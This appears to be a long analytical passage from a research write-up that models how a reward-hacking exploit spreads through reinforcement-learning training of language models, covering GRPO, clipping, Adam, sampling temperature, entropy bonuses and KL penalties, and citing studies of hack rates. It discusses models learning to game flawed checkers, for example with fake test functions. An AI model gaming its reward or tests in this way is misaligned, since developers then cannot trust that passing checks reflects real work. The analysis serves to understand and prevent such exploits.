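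If an exploit and an honest solution both earn full marks and no rollout fails, every advantage under GRPO is zero, so the policy doesn't drift. If some rollouts fail, the probabilities of both successful behaviors change. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* predicts that GRPO preserves their ratio on average, but that sampling noise slowly shifts it until only a few solutions remain. That prediction relies on the replicator form of the update. Under the softmax form, the winner-take-all effect favors the more common behavior even without noise.

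True neutral drift requires rewards that vary for reasons unrelated to behavior. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with a checker that passed correct and incorrect solutions each 50% of the time. After 1,410 steps, accuracy on new problems had risen by an average of 0.6 percentage points over five runs, compared with 8.0 points for a perfect checker, so the average outcome was close to neutral. When incorrect solutions passed 60% of the time and correct ones still passed 50%, this reward gap of only 0.1 was enough for incorrect solutions to take over, and accuracy fell from about 12.8% to 0.16%.

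### Clipping under random rewards

Random rewards sometimes have much larger effects. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. They attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which they say amplifies behaviors already common after pretraining.

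Clipping limits how far one batch can move a token's probability from its value when the rollout was sampled. The token gets no further push once its probability has risen by, say, 20% if the advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if it is negative.

If clipping limits changes to 20%, it never stops upward pushes on a token with a probability of 90%, because the upper limit would be 108%, but it stops downward pushes at 72%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the token tends to become more likely. A token with a probability of 1% can reach both limits, at 1.2% and 0.8%. The lower limit is slightly farther away on a log scale, so this token tends to become less likely. Clipping can therefore replace neutral drift with a systematic push toward common behaviors, which would work against an exploit that starts out rare.

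Clipping takes effect only when training makes several updates from the same batch, because the old and new probabilities are equal on the first update. With small steps, later updates rarely reach the clipping limits, which is why clipping could be left out of the growth laws.

Researchers disagree about whether this bias explains the better mathematics scores. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on the bias's size and concludes that it is not a meaningful learning signal. It finds that clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. It also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but finds little benefit, or even harm, in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. It attributes the gain to data contamination, meaning that the Qwen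 model had probably seen the test problems before. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

Shao et al. and Chen et al. agree that clipping with random rewards can concentrate the policy on what it already does. They disagree about why that would produce more correct answers, but that question matters less for the spread of exploits.

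Clipping can also slow an exploit that does earn more reward. If using the exploit depends on a single token, and each batch raises that token's probability by at most 20%, going from 0.1% to 50% takes more than 34 steps. In practice, one large update can exceed the 20% limit. An exploit that depends on many tokens can also spread faster, because each of those tokens can become 20% more likely in the same step.

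### Why Adam changes the predictions

So far the learning rate has multiplied the gradient directly. Most language-model training uses Adam, an optimizer that divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by its recent root mean square. This division changes the effective learning rate for a rare signal.

Consider a parameter that only exploit rollouts affect, with every hit contributing a gradient of the same size. The average gradient of a batch is proportional to p. Its mean square is proportional to p² + p/N, where the second term comes from the random number of hits. While the exploit is very rare, the root mean square is therefore proportional to √p. Adam's average step is roughly

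η√(Np / (1+Np))

With a batch size of N = 256, Adam's step is 0.16η when the exploit's probability p is 0.01%, 0.45η when p is 0.1% and 0.85η when p is 1%. The plain gradient step would grow a hundredfold over this range, but Adam's grows only about fivefold. While p is below 1/N, the exploit spreads according to a square-root law. Once p is above 1/N, the exploit's log-odds rise at a nearly constant rate, as under the replicator law.

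Several simple predictions then fail. Doubling the reward gap no longer halves the delay, because the size of the hit cancels. For the same reason, a larger group no longer has an advantage. The batch size now affects the number of steps, because the step grows with √N while the exploit is very rare. Only the inverse relationship between delay and learning rate is unchanged.

Adam scales its updates using running averages of past gradients, so the first few hits can move a parameter more than later ones. With the common decay settings of 0.9 for the average gradient and 0.999 for the average squared gradient, a hit after a very long quiet period moves the parameter by about 32η in total, mostly over the next 20 or so steps. If hits arrive every 100 steps, each moves it by only about 10η. The larger effect of early hits would make the timing of onset less predictable.

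However, few parameters in a language model respond only to the exploit. If ordinary rollouts also produce large gradients in the same parameters, those gradients determine the root mean square. Adam then divides the exploit's average gradient by a number that hardly depends on p, so growth follows the plain-gradient law again, with an effective learning rate that depends on how noisy the rest of training is. That noise may decline as the model masters the ordinary task and more groups have identical rewards, which could make the exploit grow faster late in a run even if the developer never changes the learning rate.

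Comparing runs with different batch sizes could show which case applies. If ordinary gradients dominate, doubling an already large batch should leave the number of steps to onset almost unchanged. If the exploit depends on parameters that are largely its own and its initial probability is far below 1/N, the same change should reduce the number of steps by up to 29%.

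## Sampling temperature and entropy bonuses

Developers who want a model to try more varied responses during training usually raise the sampling temperature or add an entropy bonus. The sampler divides the model's logits by the temperature before choosing a token, so a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over many options. Neither tool can create a type that is absent, so both differ from mutation, to which people often compare them.

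### Mutation as an inflow

The replicator–mutator equation combines selection with mutation. If type i has share x_i and fitness f_i, then

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j Q_ji − x_i f̄

where Q_ji is the fraction of type j's offspring that belong to type i, and f̄ is the average fitness. *Cancer quasispecies and stem-like adaptive aneuploidy* writes a version by the chemist Manfred Eigen, which separates a type's own growth from the inflow from all other types. The inflow doesn't depend on the type's own share, so a type with a share of zero can still appear.

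Suppose that each training step turns a fraction μ of ordinary behavior into the exploit, with no flow back. Under the replicator law,

dp/dt = ηΔ · p(1−p) + μ(1−p)

If ηΔ is 0.1 and μ is one in a million, the exploit goes from zero to half of the rollouts in about 115 steps. The same inflow matters even more under the plain gradient, where selection alone is very slow at low frequencies. For an exploit that starts at 0.01%, it cuts the delay from about 100,000 steps to about 5,000. Learning on other prompts could supply such an inflow.

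Temperature and entropy bonuses can both favor a rare exploit, but their effect on p shrinks to zero as p does, so only the inflow matches the mutation term in the equation.

### When one token decides

Suppose a single token decides whether a response uses the exploit. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) notes that with two options, the softmax depends only on the scaled difference between their scores. Sampling at temperature T therefore divides the log-odds by T. An exploit with p0 = 0.0001 has log-odds of −9.21. At temperature 0.7, the log-odds become −13.16, a probability of about 0.0000019. At temperature 1.2, they become −7.68, a probability of about 0.00046.

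With 256 rollouts per step, the exploit first appears after an average of about 2,000 steps at temperature 0.7, 40 steps at 1 and 9 steps at 1.2. The differences are smaller if ordinary behavior can begin with any of several tokens. With ten equally likely tokens, the exploit's probability is 0.0000052 at temperature 0.7 and 0.00032 at 1.2.

Temperature also affects how likely a search before training is to find an exploit. A search of 10,000 rollouts from the starting model has a 63% chance of finding this exploit, but the chance falls to 2% if the rollouts are sampled at temperature 0.7.

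Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, can prevent the exploit from being sampled at any batch size. It keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a cutoff, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. Here the ordinary token alone has a probability of 0.9999, so even a cutoff of 0.999 discards the exploit's token. A token with the same probability as the exploit's could be kept where the model is less certain. At a cutoff of 0.95, it is kept if it and all less likely tokens have a total probability above 0.05.

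*Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (Lee-Jenkins, 2025) shows that under replicator dynamics, a discarded token's probability stays at zero during decoding with fixed scores. The result does not cover training, where the sampler discards the token but the model still assigns it a probability of 0.01%. If learning from other responses raises that probability above the sampler's cutoff, the exploit becomes possible again.

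### Exploits that need several unlikely tokens

At temperature 1, three independent choices, each with a probability of 1%, have a joint probability of one in a million. A temperature of 1.2 raises each probability to 2.1% and the joint probability to nearly ten in a million. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the joint probability to about three in a billion.

The effect of temperature on an exploit depends mainly on the joint probability of its tokens. An exploit that needs two tokens at 1% each behaves almost exactly like one that needs a single token at 0.01%. Nucleus sampling applies its cutoff to each token separately, so how the exploit is split into tokens matters much more. An exploit that needs four two-way choices at 10% each also has a joint probability of 0.01%, but a cutoff of 0.95 keeps all four.

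A higher temperature also causes more mistakes in routine tokens. Say an exploit needs 200 of them, each correct 99.9% of the time at temperature 1. The chance of getting them all right falls from 82% at temperature 1 to 53% at 1.2 and 0.2% at 2. If the exploit also needs the decisive token from the earlier example, a working version is most likely near temperature 1.4, where it is about four times as likely as at temperature 1. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026), which includes GRPO runs at fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, also reports that too much or too little randomness makes high-reward rollouts less likely.

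These mistakes do more damage to long honest solutions than to short exploits. The chance that a response with 1,000 routine tokens is error-free falls from 37% at temperature 1 to 4% at 1.2. A higher temperature can therefore widen the reward gap in favor of a short exploit, but it does little to help a model discover a new strategy. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that temperature sampling does not systematically encourage structural or deep exploration.

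### Sampling from one policy and training another

When the temperature isn't 1, the policy that produces the rollouts differs from the one that training updates, unless the training code uses the same temperature to compute the gradient. Let s be the exploit's share of sampled rollouts and p its probability at temperature 1. The plain gradient then gives

dz/dt = ηΔ · s(1−s) + ηm(s−p)

where m is the average advantage of the sampled rollouts. Subtracting the average reward makes m zero, which leaves the plain-gradient law with s in place of p. The table shows the result for an exploit with p0 = 0.0001, with delays in units of 1/(ηΔ) steps.

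| Sampling temperature | Sampled share at the start | Delay | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.00019% | 363,000 | 19,500 |
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 377 |
| 1.2 | 0.046% | 2,600 | 82 |

A higher temperature makes the takeover earlier and less abrupt. It doesn't change the endpoint, because the exploit still earns more reward than ordinary behavior. Under the replicator law, however, the exploit's log-odds grow at a rate that doesn't depend on its share, so temperature affects how long it takes to first sample the exploit but not the smooth growth that follows.

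Some methods weight each rollout by its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the sampling policy. For the rare exploit at temperature 1.2, this weight is about 0.22. The exploit then appears more often, but each occurrence has less weight, so the average update toward it is the same as at temperature 1.

If the baseline is too low, m is positive and the second term pulls the model toward whatever it sampled. This makes rare behaviors more common at temperatures above 1, even when they earn no extra reward, and rarer at temperatures below 1. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) states a related theorem for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with no baseline. In that setting, sampling above temperature 1 produces a relative increase in entropy, and sampling below 1 produces a relative decrease.

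### An entropy bonus with two behaviors

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. For the exploit and ordinary behavior, it is

H = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p)

An entropy bonus of strength τ adds τH to the average reward. The slope of H with respect to p is −z, so the slope of the whole objective is Δ − τz. The natural gradient gives

dz/dt = η(Δ − τz)

While the exploit is rare, its log-odds z is negative and the entropy bonus speeds its growth. Once the exploit's probability passes 50%, the bonus slows its growth. Growth stops at z = Δ/τ, where the odds of the exploit are exp(Δ/τ). *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* derives the same equation for the log-ratio of any two responses.

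These resting odds are a softmax of the average rewards at temperature τ, which is how an entropy bonus relates to a temperature. The −τz term stops the growth. Lee-Jenkins's replicator equation omits this term, so its solution moves toward the single highest-scoring token instead of the softmax distribution that the paper's theorem gives.

The plain gradient multiplies the same push by p(1−p):

dz/dt = ηp(1−p)(Δ − τz)

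The next table gives the predictions for an exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts with a reward gap of 1. Delays are in units of 1/η steps.

| Bonus strength (τ) | Final share | Delay, natural gradient | Delay, plain gradient | Abruptness, natural gradient | Abruptness, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 6.9 | 1,013 | 1.6 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 5.3 | 641 | 1.2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.0 | 264 | 0.8 | 13 |

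(In the last row, the width runs from 10% to 90% of the final share.) The bonus shortens the delay by a similar or larger proportion under the plain gradient, but the takeover remains far slower than under the natural gradient. With no reward gap, a bonus of 0.1 would lift a behavior from 0.1% to 10% in about 11.5/η steps under the natural gradient and about 1,740/η under the plain gradient. An entropy bonus is therefore a weak way to rescue a behavior that has become very rare.

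With only two behaviors, no entropy bonus can keep a higher-reward exploit below half of the rollouts. An entropy bonus can also keep a lower-reward exploit in the policy. If an exploit earns 1 point less than ordinary behavior, a bonus coefficient of 0.5 still leaves it at 12% of rollouts. It could then spread if a later change in the scoring meant it earned more reward than ordinary behavior.

### Behaviors that can take many forms

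The calculation changes when entropy covers whole responses. Suppose there are m equally likely ways to write the exploit and n equally likely ways to write an ordinary response. The variety within each behavior adds p ln m + (1−p) ln n to the entropy, and the resting odds become

(m/n) · exp(Δ/τ)

The exploit ends up in the majority only if Δ is greater than τ ln(n/m). With a reward gap Δ of 0.5 and a bonus τ of 0.1, the exploit would make up 99.3% of rollouts if the two behaviors had equally many forms, but only 13% if ordinary behavior had 1,000 times as many (n/m = 1,000). But some exploits have more forms than ordinary behavior does. A response with a fake test function can contain almost any code that compiles, while a correct solution has to solve the problem.

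Eigen's error threshold describes a similar contest between quality and numbers. In the simplest model, one "master" sequence of L letters copies itself σ times as fast as every other sequence, and copies each letter correctly with probability q. It persists only if σq^L > 1, or

L < ln σ / (−ln q)

If σ is 10 and q is 99%, the limit is 229 letters. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* extends the formula to allow for harmless mutations. If a fifth of mutations are harmless, the limit rises only to 287. According to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, a population beyond the threshold loses the master sequence and drifts through the space of possible sequences.

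Of the three mechanisms, an entropy bonus over whole responses most resembles this threshold. The number of possible responses tends to grow exponentially with length, so the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to length, as copying errors do in Eigen's formula. Suppose ordinary responses have an entropy of 0.3 per token and the exploit has one fixed form of the same length. With a reward gap of 1 and a bonus of 0.01, the exploit wins only if it is shorter than about 333 tokens. High temperature also causes copying errors, but a model can learn to reduce them by becoming more certain of each token, whereas Eigen's error rate is fixed.

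The length limit depends on how the training code defines entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the entropy of a whole response, which sums the uncertainty of every token, from the average entropy per token. If the bonus uses the average, the factor of length disappears.

Entropy also ignores what the responses mean. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* points out that it cannot distinguish rephrasings of one idea from different strategies. The paper proposes an additional penalty for concentrating on similar correct responses. If the checker is flawed, that penalty could favor an exploit, because the checker counts it as correct and it looks unlike the legitimate solutions.

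### Entropy collapse and clipping

Without countermeasures, entropy usually falls quickly when language models train on reasoning problems. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. The validation score R closely followed R = −a·e^H + b, where H is the entropy and a and b are constants fitted to each model. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) also find that many policy-gradient methods reduce entropy, and that numerical precision can noticeably affect how it changes.

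Cui and colleagues trace the decline in entropy to the covariance between an action's probability and its advantage. Reinforcing a likely action lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. In the two-arm model, a takeover should therefore raise entropy until the exploit reaches half of the rollouts, then lower it. But a two-way choice has at most 0.69 nats of entropy. In a response of 1,000 tokens, that adds at most 0.0007 nats to the average entropy per token, so the usual entropy chart would probably not show a takeover.

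To slow the collapse, Cui and colleagues limit updates on the small fraction of tokens with the highest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method drops these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 45.8 over seven mathematics benchmarks with GRPO, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. A rare, high-reward exploit has negative covariance, so these methods should slow its growth only after it becomes common.

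*DAPO* (2025) addresses the same problem by raising the upper clipping limit from the usual 20% to 28%, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability in each step. The lower limit stays at 20%. With this change, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest went from 36 to 38, and its entropy stayed higher. An exploit that depends on one token and starts in 0.1% of rollouts would need at least about 25 steps to reach half of them, down from about 34 with the usual limit.

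### Temperature and entropy sweeps

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 during training on mathematics problems, with 64 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. At 0.6, entropy either started extremely low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and the model learned more slowly. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compares 0.6 with 1.2 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rewards at 1.2 were lower at first but eventually overtook those at 0.6, and the higher temperature also did better late in training. It delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it.

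In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the run with the highest temperature did not keep the highest entropy. Entropy started near 0.15 at temperature 0.6, 0.26 at 0.85 and 0.4 at 1.0, but it later rose to about 0.38 in the run at 0.85 and fell to about 0.22 in the run at 1.0. Short sweeps can also mislead, since the ranking of temperatures can reverse as training continues, according to *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025).

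Entropy bonuses are harder to tune. The Skywork team tried five strengths on one model. At 0.0001, entropy still collapsed toward zero. At 0.0005 and above, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down. With the strength fixed at 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose steadily on another. The two-arm model predicts a smooth approach to a resting point, so it doesn't explain the runaway growth in entropy. The team suspects that a bonus computed over the whole vocabulary can raise the probability of many unintended tokens. After these experiments, the team switched to a bonus that turns on only when entropy drops below a target.

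More entropy doesn't reliably mean better results. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still scored 71.0% on MATH500.

These sweeps mostly measured accuracy in mathematics and coding, and none measured how an exploit's onset depends on temperature or entropy. The Skywork report describes one case that resembled reward hacking, in which the model produced more and more cut-off responses after the team excluded them from the advantage calculation. That experiment did not vary temperature or the entropy bonus.

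### Evidence from actual exploits

Deng and colleagues found that sampling more rollouts per prompt can make exploitation start earlier. This supports the idea that wider sampling finds exploits sooner, but it doesn't test the effect of temperature.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classified how reward hacking emerged under different reinforcement-learning algorithms. Onset was gradual in 78% of cases with SAC, which maximizes reward plus entropy, compared with 67% overall. This fits the prediction that an entropy bonus makes a takeover less abrupt. But SAC differs from the other algorithms in many ways, and A3C, which also commonly uses an entropy bonus, had more sudden onsets than average.

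*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often models hacked at different temperatures, but only after training. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to hack through supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did so in 85.0% of responses at temperature 1 and 96.3% when it always chose the most likely token. The rate changed little for a three-billion-parameter model trained only with reinforcement learning. That could happen if the model almost always hacks on some prompts and almost never on others, since temperature has little effect on nearly certain choices.

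Evaluation settings can therefore change the apparent shape of a takeover. *Scaling Up RL* evaluates its models at temperature 0.6. If a one-token exploit grew under the replicator law, that temperature would leave the 50% point unchanged but shrink the measured width of the takeover to 60% of its value at temperature 1. *DAPO* evaluates at temperature 1 with a nucleus cutoff of 0.7. With that cutoff, the measured hack rate would stay at zero until the exploit's probability passed 30%, then jump to 30%.

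## KL penalties and the reward gap at which the exploit dominates

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. It subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average reward:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π0(y))

A KL penalty with coefficient β takes 2.3β points of reward from a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference π0. The penalty pulls the two behaviors back toward their initial shares, whereas an entropy bonus pulls them toward equal shares and so helps a rare exploit.

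Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that several recent projects dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards because it slows training. In the two-arm model without a penalty, the exploit eventually takes over nearly all rollouts even if the reward gap is small. A penalty prevents this unless the gap exceeds a threshold.

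### The exponential tilt

The best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exponential tilt of the reference model. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the penalized objective, which becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*.

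The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In 2010, Ziebart derived the special case where the reference is uniform. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the language-model version as a Bayesian update, where the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the tilted distribution is the posterior. A smaller β therefore makes the same reward count as stronger evidence.

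### The dominance threshold

Suppose that every exploit response earns the same reward and every ordinary response earns Δ less. The tilt then multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(Δ/β), so the final log-odds are

z = z0 + Δ/β

The exploit ends up in more than half of the rollouts when

Δ > β ln((1−p0)/p0)

| β | Gap needed, p0 = 0.01 | Gap needed, p0 = 0.0001 | Final share if Δ = 1, p0 = 0.01 | Final share if Δ = 1, p0 = 0.0001 |
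|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0046 | 0.0092 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 100% | 99.998% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 99.6% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 60% | 1.5% |

Rarity gives little protection, because the reward gap at which an exploit dominates depends on the logarithm of p0, the exploit's probability under the reference policy. Lowering p0 from 1% to 0.01% only about doubles that gap. The penalty strength β matters more, since the gap is proportional to it. Only the size of β relative to the rewards matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

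Under Deng and colleagues' scoring rule, the gap was 2.4 points on a problem that ordinary code solves 20% of the time and 0.3 points on one that it solves 90% of the time. With β = 0.1 and p0 = 1%, this formula predicts that the exploit takes over on the hard problem but levels off at 17% on the easy one.

### Unequal rewards within a behavior

That prediction treats all ordinary responses as if they earned the average, which can be badly wrong. The tilt acts on each response separately, so it also favors the best ordinary responses over the rest. The general formula is

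z = z0 + ln E_exploit[exp(r/β)] − ln E_ordinary[exp(r/β)]

where each average is over the reference model's own responses of that kind. If rewards within each behavior follow a normal distribution with standard deviations s_e for the exploit and s_o for ordinary behavior, this becomes

z = z0 + Δ/β + (s_e² − s_o²)/(2β²)

With β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.3 in reward among exploit responses adds 4.5 to the exploit's final log-odds, the same as raising their average reward by 0.45. This effect comes only from reward differences between responses. If the scorer gives the same response different scores at random, the reward's effect on that response's final probability depends on its average score.

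Pass-or-fail rewards are the most important case. Suppose the exploit starts at 0.1% of responses and always earns 1 point, while ordinary responses earn 1 point 20% of the time. The average gap is 0.8, so with β = 0.1 the simple formula gives the exploit a final share of 75%, but the general formula gives 0.5%. The tilt moves nearly all the probability to successful responses. Honest successes start out 200 times as common as exploits and earn the same reward, so they stay 200 times as common however weak the penalty is. If honest successes start at 0.01% instead, the exploit ends up with about 87% at β = 0.1.

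Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this property as a baseline in *Wrong the Same Way*. They point out that, at the KL optimum, training raises the total probability of the responses that the checker accepts but preserves the odds between any two with the same reward. A correct solution and an exploit that both pass should keep their original probability ratio for every positive β. The dominance threshold therefore applies when the exploit gets a higher reward than even good ordinary responses, or when the model almost never passes without an exploit.

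Actual training can differ from the filter. Under the plain policy gradient, when two behaviors earn equal reward, the probability of the more common one rises relative to the other. Parameters shared between prompts can also raise or lower the exploit's probability.

### How a penalty changes the delay

The slope of the KL divergence with respect to p is z − z0. Under replicator updates, with uniform rewards inside each behavior, the log-odds therefore follow

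dz/dt = η(Δ − β(z − z0))

Population geneticists would call this negative frequency-dependent selection, since the exploit's advantage shrinks as it becomes more common. The solution is

z = z0 + (Δ/β)(1 − e^(−ηβt))

Setting z to zero and writing L for ln((1−p0)/p0) gives the delay:

t50 = −(1/(ηβ)) · ln(1 − βL/Δ)

The next table applies this to the baseline exploit, which starts at 0.1% and gains 0.1 in log-odds per step without a penalty (η = 0.1 and Δ = 1).

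| β | Delay (steps) | Final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 72 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 85 | 99.9998% |
| 0.1 | 117 | 96% |
| 0.14 | 244 | 56% |
| 0.15 | never reaches half | 44% |
| 0.2 | never reaches half | 13% |

A weak penalty barely changes the delay before the exploit takes over. For small β, the delay grows by a fraction of about βL/(2Δ), which is 3% at β = 0.01. It rises sharply only when β is very close to the threshold, here 0.145, where it becomes infinite. A penalty is therefore a poor way to delay the takeover, because most values of β either prevent it or postpone it only slightly.

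The delay is even less sensitive to the penalty under the plain gradient, which spends most of that time near p0, where z has hardly moved and the penalty is close to zero. A penalty of 0.1 lengthens the delay by about 70% under the replicator law but only about 14% under the plain gradient. The threshold is the same under both, because the plain gradient's extra factor p(1−p) multiplies both the reward and the penalty.

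A KL penalty can also explain a hack rate that levels off partway. If so, halving β should double the distance in log-odds between the starting point and the plateau.

### Resting points under GRPO

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation but leaves the penalty as it is, so the threshold changes. Rad and colleagues show that for pass-or-fail rewards, the gap between the two behaviors' advantages equals the reward gap divided by this standard deviation. When only the exploit earns reward, the result is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is the same as 2cosh(z/2), or e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2). With large groups,

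dz/dt = ηp(1−p) · [2cosh(z/2) − β(z − z0)]

and the exploit stops spreading where

β(z − z0) = 2cosh(z/2)

The right side is about 32 when the exploit is at 0.1%, falls to 2 at 50% and rises to 10 at 99%. The left side rises linearly. If β is small, the left side stays below the right side and the exploit rises to 100%. This happens for every β below about 0.28 when p0 = 0.001, below about 0.40 when p0 = 0.01, and below about 0.21 when p0 = 0.0001. As before, the size of the reward cancels out.

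Above the limit, the line crosses the curve twice. The lower crossing is stable, and a policy that starts at p0 and takes small steps comes to rest there. The upper crossing is unstable, and a policy that is already beyond it continues toward 100%. For p0 = 0.001:

| β | Stable low share | Share above which the exploit runs away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 96% |
| 1 | 6% | 99.3% |

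A developer who notices an exploit late may therefore be unable to reverse it by adding a KL penalty. If the exploit has reached 97% of rollouts, a penalty of 0.5 toward the original model would not reduce that share, although the same penalty applied from the start would have held it at 17%.

Small groups weaken the runaway. In a group of 16, normalization can't raise the advantage gap above √15 (about 3.87), while the penalty keeps growing with z. At β = 0.5, the upper crossing disappears and the exploit returns to the low share from any starting point. At β = 0.3, the exploit still runs away, but its share levels off near 99.7%.

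If ordinary behavior keeps succeeding 20% of the time, the advantage gap is 2 while the exploit is rare and 1.63 when it makes up half of the rollouts. An exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts then passes 50% if β is below about 0.24. Without normalization, the threshold would be 0.12, so in this example GRPO needs twice as large a β to keep the exploit below 50%.

### A check against Mroueh's recursion

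Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzes the same penalty without assuming small steps. Each iteration computes GRPO advantages from the previous policy and then solves the penalized problem exactly. In terms of log-odds,

next z = z0 + 1 / (β√(p(1−p) + ε))

where ε is a small smoothing constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0, the resting points satisfy the equation above. Mroueh also proves that any resting point has a higher success probability than the reference. Under a flawed checker, the exploit counts as a success, so the theorem applies to it too.

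Large steps change which resting point the policy reaches. At β = 1 and p0 = 0.001, the exploit's share stops at 6% with small gradient steps, but the recursion takes it to almost 100% in one iteration, and it stays there. Mroueh reports divergent behavior at β = 5. The low resting point is then at 0.86%, and Mroueh's condition for converging to it requires a β above about 5.3. Under the formula, each step overshoots that point, and the exploit's share goes from 0.1% to 35%, then to 0.15%, then to 14%.

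The smoothing constant ε matters mostly when p is near 0 or 1. Mroueh's plots use ε = 0.00001, which caps the advantage gap at 316. This value reduces the push on an exploit by 0.5% when p is 0.1% and by 29% when p is 0.001%. It also makes the runaway end at a resting point extremely close to 100%. Without the constant, the recursion is discontinuous at 0 and 1, and Mroueh can't guarantee that a resting point exists.

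In Mroueh's test with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, β = 0.1 and grade-school mathematics problems, the success rate quickly reached 100% on some prompts and oscillated on others. Both patterns occur in the recursion, but the rewards were for correct answers, so the test provides no direct evidence about exploits.

### When the reference moves

A penalty toward a fixed reference limits where the policy can end up, while a trust region limits how far a single update can move it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that the trust region keeps the advantage estimates reliable and the fixed reference keeps the policy where the reward model is reasonably accurate.

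Penalizing each update for moving away from the current policy, as a trust region does, leads to the replicator law with learning rate 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty slows a takeover but does not prevent it, because it never pulls the exploit's log-odds back toward their initial value.

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Each reset makes the progress so far free of charge, and the next round adds a new tilt on top. If every round runs to its optimum, the log-odds after i rounds are

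z = z0 + iΔ/β

which is the optimum for a single penalty of β/i, as Ackermann and colleagues also find. Take an exploit with p0 = 0.0001, a gap of 1 and β = 0.2. It ends the first round at 1.5%, the second at 69% and the third at 99.7%. A developer who checked the hack rate after the first round might conclude that the penalty was strong enough.

A reference that follows the policy continuously has a similar effect. If it closes a fraction ρ of the distance in log-odds at each step, the exploit's log-odds eventually rise at a steady rate of

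ηΔ · ρ/(ρ + ηβ)

With η = 0.1, β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.01, the exploit spreads at a third of its unpenalized speed and never stops. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a related problem in an image generator rewarded for legible text. When the moving reference followed the model quickly, training converged faster, but the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. One of their remedies was to add a penalty for diverging from the original model, whose weights stay fixed.

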